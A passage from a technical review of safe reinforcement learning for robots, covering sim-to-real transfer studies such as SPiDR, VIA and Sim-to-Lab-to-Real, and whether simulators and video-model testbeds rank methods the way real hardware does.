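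As and colleagues prove that if the extra cost is always at least as large as the error term in the bound, any policy that meets the limit in training also meets it on the real system. This condition is hard to meet. They show that the variance can cover the error, except for a remainder that grows with the sim-to-real gap, if the real system behaves much like the randomized mixture and the future cost changes smoothly with the state.

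Either assumption can fail. If every simulator leaves out wheel slip, they all predict the same outcome for a turn in which the real robot would skid, so the turn receives no extra penalty. The smoothness assumption is doubtful whenever a millimetre determines whether the robot touches a wall.

### Testing SPiDR in altered simulators

As and colleagues first ran sim-to-sim tests on six tasks, with five seeds each. In five of the tasks, they changed a physical property that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a pole or the friction under a four-legged robot. In the sixth, they trained a race car on a simple steering model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it on a model that included them.

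SPiDR stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while plain domain randomization and training in a single simulator both exceeded it on all six. RAMU, a method that trains in one simulator but estimates costs pessimistically, did about as well as SPiDR on the standard walking and balancing tasks but exceeded the limit with the race car.

The race car is the most interesting case because none of its training simulators modelled some of the tyre forces that act on the real car. SPiDR may have worked because the simple models happen to disagree most at high throttle, which is also when real tyres slip, but such a match isn't guaranteed. Domain randomization still broke the safety limit even when As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

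SPiDR adds little computation. In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators per step, eight were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using up to 32 barely lengthened training. SPiDR also worked with camera images on a cart-and-pole task, though they didn't repeat this test on hardware. The policy received three small greyscale images, while the extra cost was computed from the exact simulated state.

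### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues then tested the policies on two real machines. They note that earlier researchers who combined cost limits with domain randomization on legged robots checked the limits only in simulation.

| | Remote-controlled race car | Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal without hitting obstacles | Follow commands for speed and turning |
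| Cost | The car's kinetic energy when it hits an obstacle, plus 1 per step outside the arena | 1 per step when any joint passes 75 percent of its limit |
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Domain randomization | Within the limit in simulation, far above it in reality | Within the limit in simulation, far above it in reality |
| SPiDR | Within the limit in reality | Within the limit in reality |
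| Reward in reality | Higher with SPiDR | Similar for both |

SPiDR earned more reward with the car because its cautious policy drove more slowly, while the other policy often overshot the goal. Unlike Safety Gym's default cost, the car's cost also depends on the kinetic energy of a collision, which grows with the square of speed, so a collision at twice the speed has four times the cost.

The Go1 results held when As and colleagues replaced SAC with PPO. SPiDR's policies completed every run without falling, while RAMU's completed only 12 percent. The comparison is unfair to RAMU, which was trained without domain randomization and with its default settings. As and colleagues suggest that combining the two might work better.

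A simpler way to leave a margin is to train with a stricter limit. For the car, As and colleagues tried training limits of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the cost on the real car, but neither brought it within the actual limit. With the limit at zero, training did not produce a policy that met it even in simulation, much as agents struggled under a zero limit in HASARD. A stricter limit also applies the same caution everywhere, including in situations that the simulator models accurately.

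These are the clearest hardware results for safe RL among the studies discussed here, but they come from few trials. Ten runs without a fall are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a policy that falls in up to a quarter of its runs. SPiDR also still needs someone to choose λ. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a high value and lowering it until the real cost is close to the limit. The first deployment is safe only if the starting value is high enough, which the developer has to judge from experience. Each later reduction uses real data and moves the policy back towards its limit. A test such as Dejavu's could check each new policy against recorded data before the robot runs it.

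### Five hundred runs on a Jackal

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger real-world test. Its method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes rather than of all episodes. VIA trained a policy on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a laser rangefinder, in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. A step has a cost of 1 when the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle.

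After training, He and colleagues check the policy at each state along its recorded paths. They assume every sensor reading may be off by up to 0.01 and calculate the range of actions the network could then choose. They simulate nine actions from this range for one control step, and the state passes if none causes a collision. The "safety rate" is the share of states that pass.

They then ran the policy 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a different wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulated arena.

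| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, runs that reached the goal | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safety rate, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

The real robot collided almost five times as often as the simulated one, in about 40 of the 500 runs, yet their safety rates were nearly identical. He et al. conclude from these rates that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world. But the safety rate hardly reflects the collisions because it is the percentage of states that are safe, and a robot that eventually crashes is in no danger for most of the run. Even in the runs that ended in a collision, 91 percent of states counted as safe. If 8 percent of runs have a safety rate of 91.0 percent and the rest have 99.9 percent, the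 average is 99.2 percent, exactly the reported figure.

The check also covers only errors in sensor readings over a single step. He et al. attribute the robot's lower success rate partly to motor delays, which the check omits. Anyone deciding whether to deploy this robot should look at the collision rate.

The laboratory matched the simulated layout, so the experiment by He and colleagues tested whether the policy copes with a change of robot, sensors and motors, but not with unfamiliar rooms. They also give no real-world collision rates for the other methods, so we can't tell from the 8 percent collision rate whether limiting the worst episodes transfers better than limiting the average.

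### A backup policy for unfamiliar rooms

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) tested a robot in unfamiliar rooms. One policy steers the robot toward the goal, and another only avoids obstacles and takes over when the first proposes a dangerous action.

A third network, the safety critic, decides when to switch. It learns a value for each observation and action from this rule:

value = (1 − γ) × g + γ × max(g, lowest value available at the next step)

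Here g measures the current danger. It can be the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, so it rises as the robot gets closer and reaches zero on contact. As γ rises from 0.8 towards 1 during training, the value approaches the highest g still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can after the proposed action. Suppose the robot is 60 centimetres from a chair, and its proposed action would bring it within 10 centimetres even if it acted as safely as possible afterwards. The value is then −0.10, which is above a threshold of −0.15, so the backup policy takes over.

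This rule depends only on the worst moment, unlike an average cost limit. It also lets the critic learn from near misses. Hsu and colleagues report that this reduced safety violations by up to 77 percent in the second stage of training and up to 38 percent in testing, compared with earlier critics that learned only whether a violation had occurred.

The method has three stages. In "Sim", the robot learns in a wide variety of artificial rooms, where collisions don't matter. In "Lab", it practises in rooms that resemble its destination, with the backup policy switched on. "Real" is deployment. The Lab stage also produces a statistical bound. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, and any collision makes the score 0. With a probability of at least 1 − δ:

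average score in new rooms ≥ average score in Lab rooms − √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

N is the number of Lab rooms, and KL measures how much the Lab stage changed the robot's behaviour. If the average Lab score is 0.90, KL is 5 and δ is 1 percent, the guaranteed average in new rooms is 0.82 with 1,000 Lab rooms and 0.65 with 100. Hsu and colleagues obtained bounds between 70 and 90 percent.

The bound assumes that the new rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* acknowledges that the Lab rooms in its experiments were also simulated, because building hundreds of real ones would take enormous resources. The bound therefore covers new simulated rooms. It extends to real rooms only if the simulated ones match them in appearance and physics, which is uncertain.

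The evidence about real rooms comes from a separate test of a four-legged robot, which made three runs in each of ten indoor spaces using only colour images. Hsu and colleagues report that it generalised well. But 30 runs can't confirm such a bound very precisely, since a robot with a true success rate of 80 percent could easily succeed from 20 to 28 times.

### Learning the task first or safety first

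Developers could also carry over only part of what an agent has learned. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic on one set of tasks, then used it to restrict the agent while it learned new ones. In simulated navigation, walking and object handling, agents restricted this way learned faster and had far fewer incidents, such as falls and dropped objects. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) also deals with moving constrained agents to new environments.

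Tomilin and colleagues tried the opposite order in CRAX. They trained PPO without constraints on the hardest level of a task, then used the resulting network as the starting point for a safe method on the same level. They call this "safety transfer", although the transferred network had learned nothing about safety. It helped in only one of four tasks, Pathway, where agents trained directly with the safe methods had been too cautious and incurred less cost than the limit allowed. In Reach, every method except FOCOPS finished above the cost limit.

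Starting on easier levels worked better, improving results in Pathway and Height, and for most methods in Reach. These results are all from simulation, but the Reach result is a reason for caution about adding a cost limit to a robot policy first trained only for performance.

### Does a more accurate simulator transfer better?

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that policies for indoor robot navigation transferred better to real robots when they were trained in a less accurate simulator.

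The policy receives depth images and chooses forward, sideways and turning speeds once a second. In the simple, "kinematic" simulator, the robot jumps straight to the position it would reach at those speeds, unless something is in the way. In the detailed, "dynamic" simulator, a controller turns the chosen speeds into forces at the leg joints, and the Bullet physics engine computes the movement 240 times a second.

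Both kinds of policy ran on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby that was not used in training. Each row of the table covers 15 real runs, with three trained policies each running five routes. Spot's own safety system prevented actual contact, so the tests counted near-collisions, in which Spot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle.

| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on Spot | Near-collisions per run |
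|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, dynamic | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| iGibson, dynamic | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
| Habitat, kinematic | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |
| Habitat, kinematic with measured motion errors | 80% | 100% | 2.8 |

Speed is one reason for the difference. In a longer experiment with a smaller robot, the kinematic simulator ran 500 million steps in three days, while the dynamic one ran 50 million in seven. The policy trained in the kinematic simulator did better even when Truong and colleagues tested both policies in the dynamic one.

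The other reason they give is overfitting. A policy trained in Habitat's dynamic simulation succeeded in 50 percent of episodes in that simulation but only 22 percent in iGibson's, although both simulators use Bullet. It had learned to compensate for the behavior of one walking controller. Spot has a different controller, which Boston Dynamics doesn't publish, so nobody could have simulated it accurately.

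The experiment therefore compared a simple model with a detailed but wrong one, and doesn't show what an accurate model of Spot would have achieved. The simple model's speed advantage has also shrunk since 2022, because GPU simulators such as CRAX compute detailed physics much faster. A little realism did help. Truong and colleagues recorded 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds. Adding similar errors to the kinematic simulator made the robot's paths more efficient and slightly reduced near-collisions.

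Spot moved at no more than half a metre per second, and its built-in controller handled its balance. At that speed, a wheeled robot needs less than 2 centimetres to brake on a dry floor and about 6 on a wet one, so ignoring friction in the simulator makes little difference. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 77 centimetres more to brake on the wet floor than on the dry one.

The race car in *SPiDR* fits this explanation. Its training simulator used a simple motion model without tyre forces, and with ordinary domain randomization the policy broke its limit on the real car. *SPiDR* didn't include a policy trained on the more detailed model for comparison, so the cause could lie elsewhere. Policies trained with simple physics can also transfer poorly at low speed. RVN-Bench simply stops a robot when something blocks it, and the policy trained on its simulated routes collided far more often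 in real buildings.

How much physics a simulator needs depends on what the safety constraint limits. For a limit on collisions at walking pace, the simulator needs to model little more than the robot's shape and its typical movement errors. A simulator that moves the robot as a single block can't represent the Go1's limit on joint angles, because it doesn't model the joints. Truong and colleagues themselves say that walking controllers and robot hands need accurate physics.

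### From a game engine to a robot

None of the robots in these studies ran a safe RL policy trained in a game engine. Hsu and colleagues' robot comes closest because it used only colour images, but it learned in simulated rooms built for navigation research. A HASARD policy couldn't control a robot directly, because it outputs key presses and was trained only in Doom.

Still, Truong and colleagues' result makes training in a game engine more plausible than it sounds. Their kinematic simulator moves a robot much as Doom moves a character, and the policy worked on the real robot because Spot's own controller did the walking. A game engine could be used the same way if its images looked enough like the real building and its actions were speeds instead of key presses.

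To test whether the physics engine matters, researchers could train the same safe RL method twice, once with game-like movement and once with accurate physics, keeping the camera view, actions, cost and cost limit the same. One set of runs would match the number of training steps and another the hours of computing, to separate the effect of simulator speed from that of realism. Both sets of policies would then drive the same robot among padded obstacles, slowly and fast, on dry and slippery floors. An external tracking system, like the one As and colleagues used for their car, would measure the cost. If the stopping-distance explanation is right, both sets of policies should do about equally well at 0.5 metres per second, but those trained with accurate physics should do better at 2 metres per second on the slippery floor.

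To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 8 and 4 percent, this test would need about 550 runs with each kind of policy at each speed on each floor, and more if results vary between training seeds. He and colleagues completed 500 runs, which shows that this is feasible for one condition. Researchers could spread the work across shared laboratories such as the Robotarium at Georgia Tech, where outside researchers can run their programs on small wheeled robots. JaxRobotarium connects this laboratory to a GPU simulator. The Robotarium's robots would suit the slow runs, but the fast runs on slippery floors would need a heavier machine.

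## Does a simulator rank methods as the real world does?

People who pick a method from a benchmark table expect the one that ranked first in simulation to rank first on their own machine. Researchers check this by scoring the same methods or policies in the simulator and in reality, then measuring how well the two sets of scores agree.

### Two measures of agreement

Most studies use the Pearson correlation, r. Writing Sᵢ for policy i's score in simulation, Rᵢ for its real score, and S̄ and R̄ for the averages:

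r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²)

The result is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of Pearson's r. It is lower when the simulated and real scores don't follow a straight line, even if the simulator ranks the policies correctly. It is also unreliable when the policies perform about equally well in reality, because small chance differences in the real trials can then change r drastically.

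They proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Whenever the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator misorders i and j, otherwise 0)

A simulator with a perfect ranking has an MMRV of 0.

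Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and simulated rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The correlation is 0.92. The simulator puts only the first two policies in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.067. Both figures look good, but the policy that ranks first in simulation is only second best in reality. Choosing it would mean a real success rate 0.1 lower than the best policy's, which many developers would accept.

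For costs, correct ranking is not enough, because a safe policy must also stay within a cost limit. Suppose three policies have simulated costs of 20, 22 and 24 and real costs of 26, 28 and 30. The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, but neither formula takes the limit into account. If the limit is 25, all three policies are safe in simulation and unsafe in reality. A developer who knew that real costs were always 6 higher could train to a simulated limit of 19, but would need real measurements to discover that difference.

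A safety benchmark could therefore also report how many policies are safe in simulation but unsafe in reality, and whether the policy it would recommend (the one with the highest simulated reward within the limit) stays within the limit in reality. In this example, all three policies become unsafe in reality, so any recommendation would be wrong.

### From scanned rooms to tabletop robots

Kadian and colleagues (2020) used the Pearson correlation to study robot navigation. According to Li and colleagues, Kadian's team scanned physical rooms in 3D, ran simulation-trained policies in both the scans and the rooms, and noted that policies can exploit a simulator's imperfections. This can distort a ranking as well as a score, because a method that is better at finding these imperfections will look better in the simulator.

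Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a testbed that evaluates robot-arm policies trained on real data without trying to copy the real scene exactly. They match the arm's movements by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and adjusting the simulated joints' stiffness and damping until the arm follows the recorded path. They match the scene's appearance by placing a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and taking the objects' textures from photographs. Over about 1,500 episodes, they found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance.

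SIMPLER did less well in a later comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm. The tests changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled. SIMPLER had no test that changed the object. The table gives averages over the kinds of change, and the last column counts how often the simulator's top policy was also the best on the real arm.

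| Simulator | Pearson correlation | MMRV | Right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 |

REALM's correlation is almost twice SIMPLER's, but REALM was hardly better at identifying the best model. REALM and VLA-Arena both ranked the same model, π0.5, first every time. The real-world ranking also depended on the test. GR00T N1.7 came first when the scene's appearance changed and fourth when the wording changed, so even a perfect simulator couldn't have produced one ranking that was right for every purpose.

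Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised the simulator's average correlation with real-world results from 0.79 to 0.88 and halved its MMRV. A policy that has never seen a simulator's graphics may do badly there for reasons that don't matter on the robot, and a little fine-tuning removes this problem. Too much fine-tuning made the simulator less informative, because the policies began to repeat fixed movements.

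Other researchers have automated the construction of the simulated scene. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a single video. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, its simulated results had an average correlation of 0.911 with real ones and an MMRV of 0.018. In the same test, with no policies fine-tuned for either simulator, an earlier system, PolaRiS, had a correlation more than 0.59 lower. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 360-degree photograph and also reports a strong correlation. That test used four policies, with 100 simulated and 20 real trials per configuration.

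Most of these studies rank finished policies, whereas a safe RL benchmark ranks training methods. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ranking methods by comparing four ways of teaching robots from videos of people, on four tasks. The researchers trained every method twice per task, once with simulated robot demonstrations and once with real ones, and tested each policy in the matching environment. Over the 16 combinations of method and task, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.89 and the MMRV was 0.06.

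Pooling the tasks may make this result look stronger than it is. In simulation, all four methods succeeded in 57 to 82 percent of attempts at putting a mug on a plate, but in only 2 to 35 percent of attempts at fitting a ring over a peg. A simulator would get a high correlation just by reproducing this difference in difficulty. Suppose methods A and B have simulated success rates of 0.80 and 0.75 on an easy task and 0.15 and 0.10 on a hard one. If the real rates are 0.75 and 0.80 on the easy task and 0.10 and 0.15 on the hard one, the simulator ranks the methods in the wrong order on both tasks, yet the pooled correlation is 0.99 and the MMRV is only 0.05.

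### Learned video models as testbeds

Some of the newest testbeds replace the physics engine with a video model, which predicts what a camera will see next, like the learned simulator in ReQueST. The test starts from a photograph of a real scene. The policy chooses an action based on the photograph, the video model predicts the next image from that action, and the policy responds to the predicted image. Nobody has to build 3D objects or measure friction, but small errors in each image can accumulate until objects change shape or vanish.

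Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, reduce this drift by training the model partly on its own imperfect predictions. They tested eight policies already ranked on RoboArena, a real-world leaderboard, and started the simulations from the first images of its real trials. A vision-language model scored each 30-second video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. Across 4,186 videos, the simulated scores correlated at 0.989 with the real ones, and the ranking was nearly identical. The test took 100 hours of GPU time. The correlation improved as they added trials, so part of the disagreement in smaller tests was noise.

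Video models are too slow for most training by trial and error. The model in *RoboWorld* produces about 15 images a second. So does the model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), which runs on a single consumer GPU and stays stable for more than ten minutes. At 15 images a second, the 500 million steps of a standard CRAX run would take more than a year. Wang and colleagues instead train policies to imitate people operating the simulated robot.

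Video models can also help to find unsafe behaviour. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted Veo 2, a general video model, to show a two-armed robot from four cameras at once. They first checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. It ranked eight versions of their policy accurately on ordinary tasks, although its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted which changes would most reduce the best version's performance. Unfamiliar objects reduced it most, followed by new backgrounds, and extra toys on the table reduced it least. The videos showed that one cause of failure was the robot reaching for the wrong object, such as a banana when told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush.

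The team then looked for safety problems by editing dangerous objects into photographs of the robot's table. They wanted cases where the danger depends on what the robot does, such as a request to "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. They left out plainly unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a separate filter could refuse those without running the policy. The policy behaved unsafely in some of the simulated scenes, and the team reproduced examples of this on the real robot.

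In these examples a finding transferred from simulation to reality, and nobody had to put a robot beside a real hazard to discover it. But the examples don't show how often the policy behaves unsafely, or how many dangers the video model missed. A video also contains no contact forces, so it can't supply a cost that depends on how hard the robot hits something. If an object vanishes because of a prediction error, the judge in *RoboWorld* gives credit for the progress up to that point. This is fair when measuring success, but if a glass vanishes just as the arm reaches it, nobody can tell whether the arm would have knocked it over.

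### Small samples and missing costs

A correlation based on a few policies is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.8 over five policies has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, so the simulator might be excellent or useless. *RoboWorld* reports a correlation of 0.989 over eight policies, which gives an interval from about 0.94 to 0.998. That is convincing for those eight, but new policies that perform almost as well as each other would be harder to rank.

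The real scores are uncertain too. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* used five real attempts per task for each policy and kind of change, or about 45 across all tasks. With that many attempts, if two policies both succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Some of the simulators' apparent ranking errors may therefore be errors in the real ranking.

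Details of the test can change the ranking even when the simulator stays the same. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested two models, π0.5 and X-VLA, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Both models succeeded about 98 percent of the time from the standard starting positions. When the researchers moved the target object by 4 to 12 centimetres, π0.5 still succeeded 90 percent of the time, but X-VLA succeeded only 22 percent of the time.

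They also found that an extended version of the benchmark added technical parameters to the end of most instructions. On one group of tasks, π0 led another model, SmolVLA-LP, by 36.5 percentage points with this stray text but trailed it by 12.4 points without it. Most of the changes they tried altered the size of a lead without reversing it, but a developer can't know in advance which settings matter.

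Their results also show a risk in the advice to fine-tune policies before testing them. On one task, fine-tuning left π0.5's success rate at 100 percent from the standard starting positions, but the rate from the moved positions fell from 93 to 35 percent. A test using only the standard positions would not have shown this drop. Yet when Ide and colleagues compared rankings from a second simulator with real-robot rankings, the more demanding starting positions predicted the real order no better than the standard ones.

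For safe RL, the main limitation of all these studies is that they measure correlations in task success or progress, never in cost. A robot that knocks over a glass while putting the mug on the plate still counts as successful. Success can also transfer much better than safety, as in the Jackal experiment by He and colleagues.

The SPiDR experiment by As and colleagues comes closest to a ranking test based on cost. The simulated costs alone gave no reason to reject ordinary domain randomization, which proved unsafe on both real robots. But a comparison of two methods on two robots is weak evidence of how well simulators rank safe RL methods in general.

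### PPOPID in Doom, P3O and FOCOPS in MuJoCo

Without real-world rankings, we can still check whether two simulated testbeds agree. If different methods come out best, at least one result must be wrong for any given robot. HASARD and CRAX suit this comparison well because they share a lead author, Tomilin, and test six of the same methods. HASARD called PPOPID "arguably the most effective method", while CRAX found P3O and FOCOPS strongest.

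In CRAX, a method wins a combination of task and level if it has the highest reward among the methods with a cost below the limit. There are 24 such combinations. The table also applies this rule to HASARD's Level 1 results, first strictly and then allowing costs up to 5 percent over the limit.

| Method | CRAX wins (of 24) | CRAX combinations within the limit | HASARD wins (of 6), strict | HASARD wins (of 6), 5% allowance |
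|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 2 | 5 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 1 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | not tested | not tested |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | not tested | not tested |

PPOPID's lead in HASARD depends heavily on the allowance. Under the strict rule, it wins only two of the six tasks, and two others have no winner because every method exceeds the limit. But the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because PPOPID still has only one win in CRAX with the same allowance. The two extra methods don't explain it either, because among the six methods that both testbeds share, P3O wins 11 of the 24 CRAX combinations and PPOPID wins two.

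Some of the wins in CRAX are weak evidence that one method is better than another. On Level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned the highest reward, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1 against a limit of 25, so PPOLag won with 34.3. On Level 3 of the task in which a six-legged robot must keep its feet off the floor, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because the other safe methods earned nothing. On Level 1 of Pathway, P3O beat PPOSauté by half a percent, although the confidence intervals on that task extend about 30 percent each way.

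The ranking of methods also changes from task to task within CRAX. FOCOPS did best at pushing a block among hazards but very poorly at forward walking, where it earned a Level 1 reward of 228 in Humanoid Velocity, compared with 2,443 for PPOLag. Both tasks use the same physics engine, training software and type of observation. A benchmark with more walking tasks would have ranked FOCOPS much lower.

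P3O's lead would also shrink if violations during training counted. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the methods through training on Level 1. P3O learned fastest on average, but it also had the most violations on every task where any method broke the limit, except Point Circle. In Humanoid Velocity, its average excess during training was larger than the limit. On every task where PPOPID or PPOLag broke the limit, PPOPID violated it less. PPOPID was designed to keep cost steadier, and that advantage therefore appeared in MuJoCo as well, even though its first place in HASARD did not carry over.

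### Why the two rankings can't be compared directly

HASARD and CRAX differ in more than their engines. HASARD's agents receive images, have a memory and choose among key presses, while most of CRAX's results come from agents that receive state vectors and control motors continuously. The tasks, cost limits and training programs also differ, and HASARD used half as many seeds. Any of these differences could have changed how the methods ranked.

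CRAX runs the same tasks with both kinds of observation, so it could have separated the effect of images from that of the engine. But its image experiments left out PPOPID, the method that did best with images in Doom, so nobody has tested whether PPOPID also does best with images in MuJoCo.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing the clip that PPO applies to each update. Their main experiments used a clip of 0.3, from settings that other researchers had tuned for walking without safety constraints. On Level 1 of Point Push, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O earned rewards between 25 and 34 with this clip, while FOCOPS earned 50. With a clip of 0.1, all three earned between 81 and 82. FOCOPS has no clip, and the best result from any of its own settings was 71.

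These runs used only three seeds, and with the smaller clip PPOLag stayed just within the cost limit at 24.9, while PPOPID and P3O slightly exceeded it at 25.1 and 25.9. Even so, the reward more than doubled in every case and the cost barely changed. FOCOPS's win on this task in the main table may therefore be due more to the default clip than to how the methods handle constraints.

### A test that could settle the question

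To find out which kind of simulator ranks safe RL methods correctly, researchers would have to run the same methods in a game engine, in a physics simulator and on hardware, and score them on both reward and cost. They could extend the previous section's proposed experiment from one method to several, using a wheeled robot among marked hazard zones instead of padded obstacles. They would give every method the same number of tuning attempts in each simulator and fix all settings before the first run on the robot.

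Training from scratch on the robot would take too long, so the researchers would train policies in both simulators and test them on the robot. Suppose they trained PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS with ten seeds in each simulator and ran every policy ten times on the robot. That makes 800 runs, or about 11 hours of driving if each run has 1,000 steps at 20 steps a second. If the number of hazard steps has a standard deviation of 5 between seeds and 15 between runs, this test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about nine hazard steps between two methods. Detecting a difference of four would take almost five times as many policies.

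The researchers could then compare each simulator's ranking with the ranking of its own policies on the robot, separately for each task. They would also count the policies that stayed below the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on the robot. If both simulators ranked the methods correctly, a group that only wants to compare methods could choose the faster one. If only the physics simulator did, repeating the test at low speed would show whether the game engine fails because it leaves out braking and grip. Testing one wheeled robot on one task wouldn't be enough to answer the question for legged robots or robot hands. Their rankings may differ from a wheeled robot's as much as FOCOPS's results on pushing differ from its results on walking.
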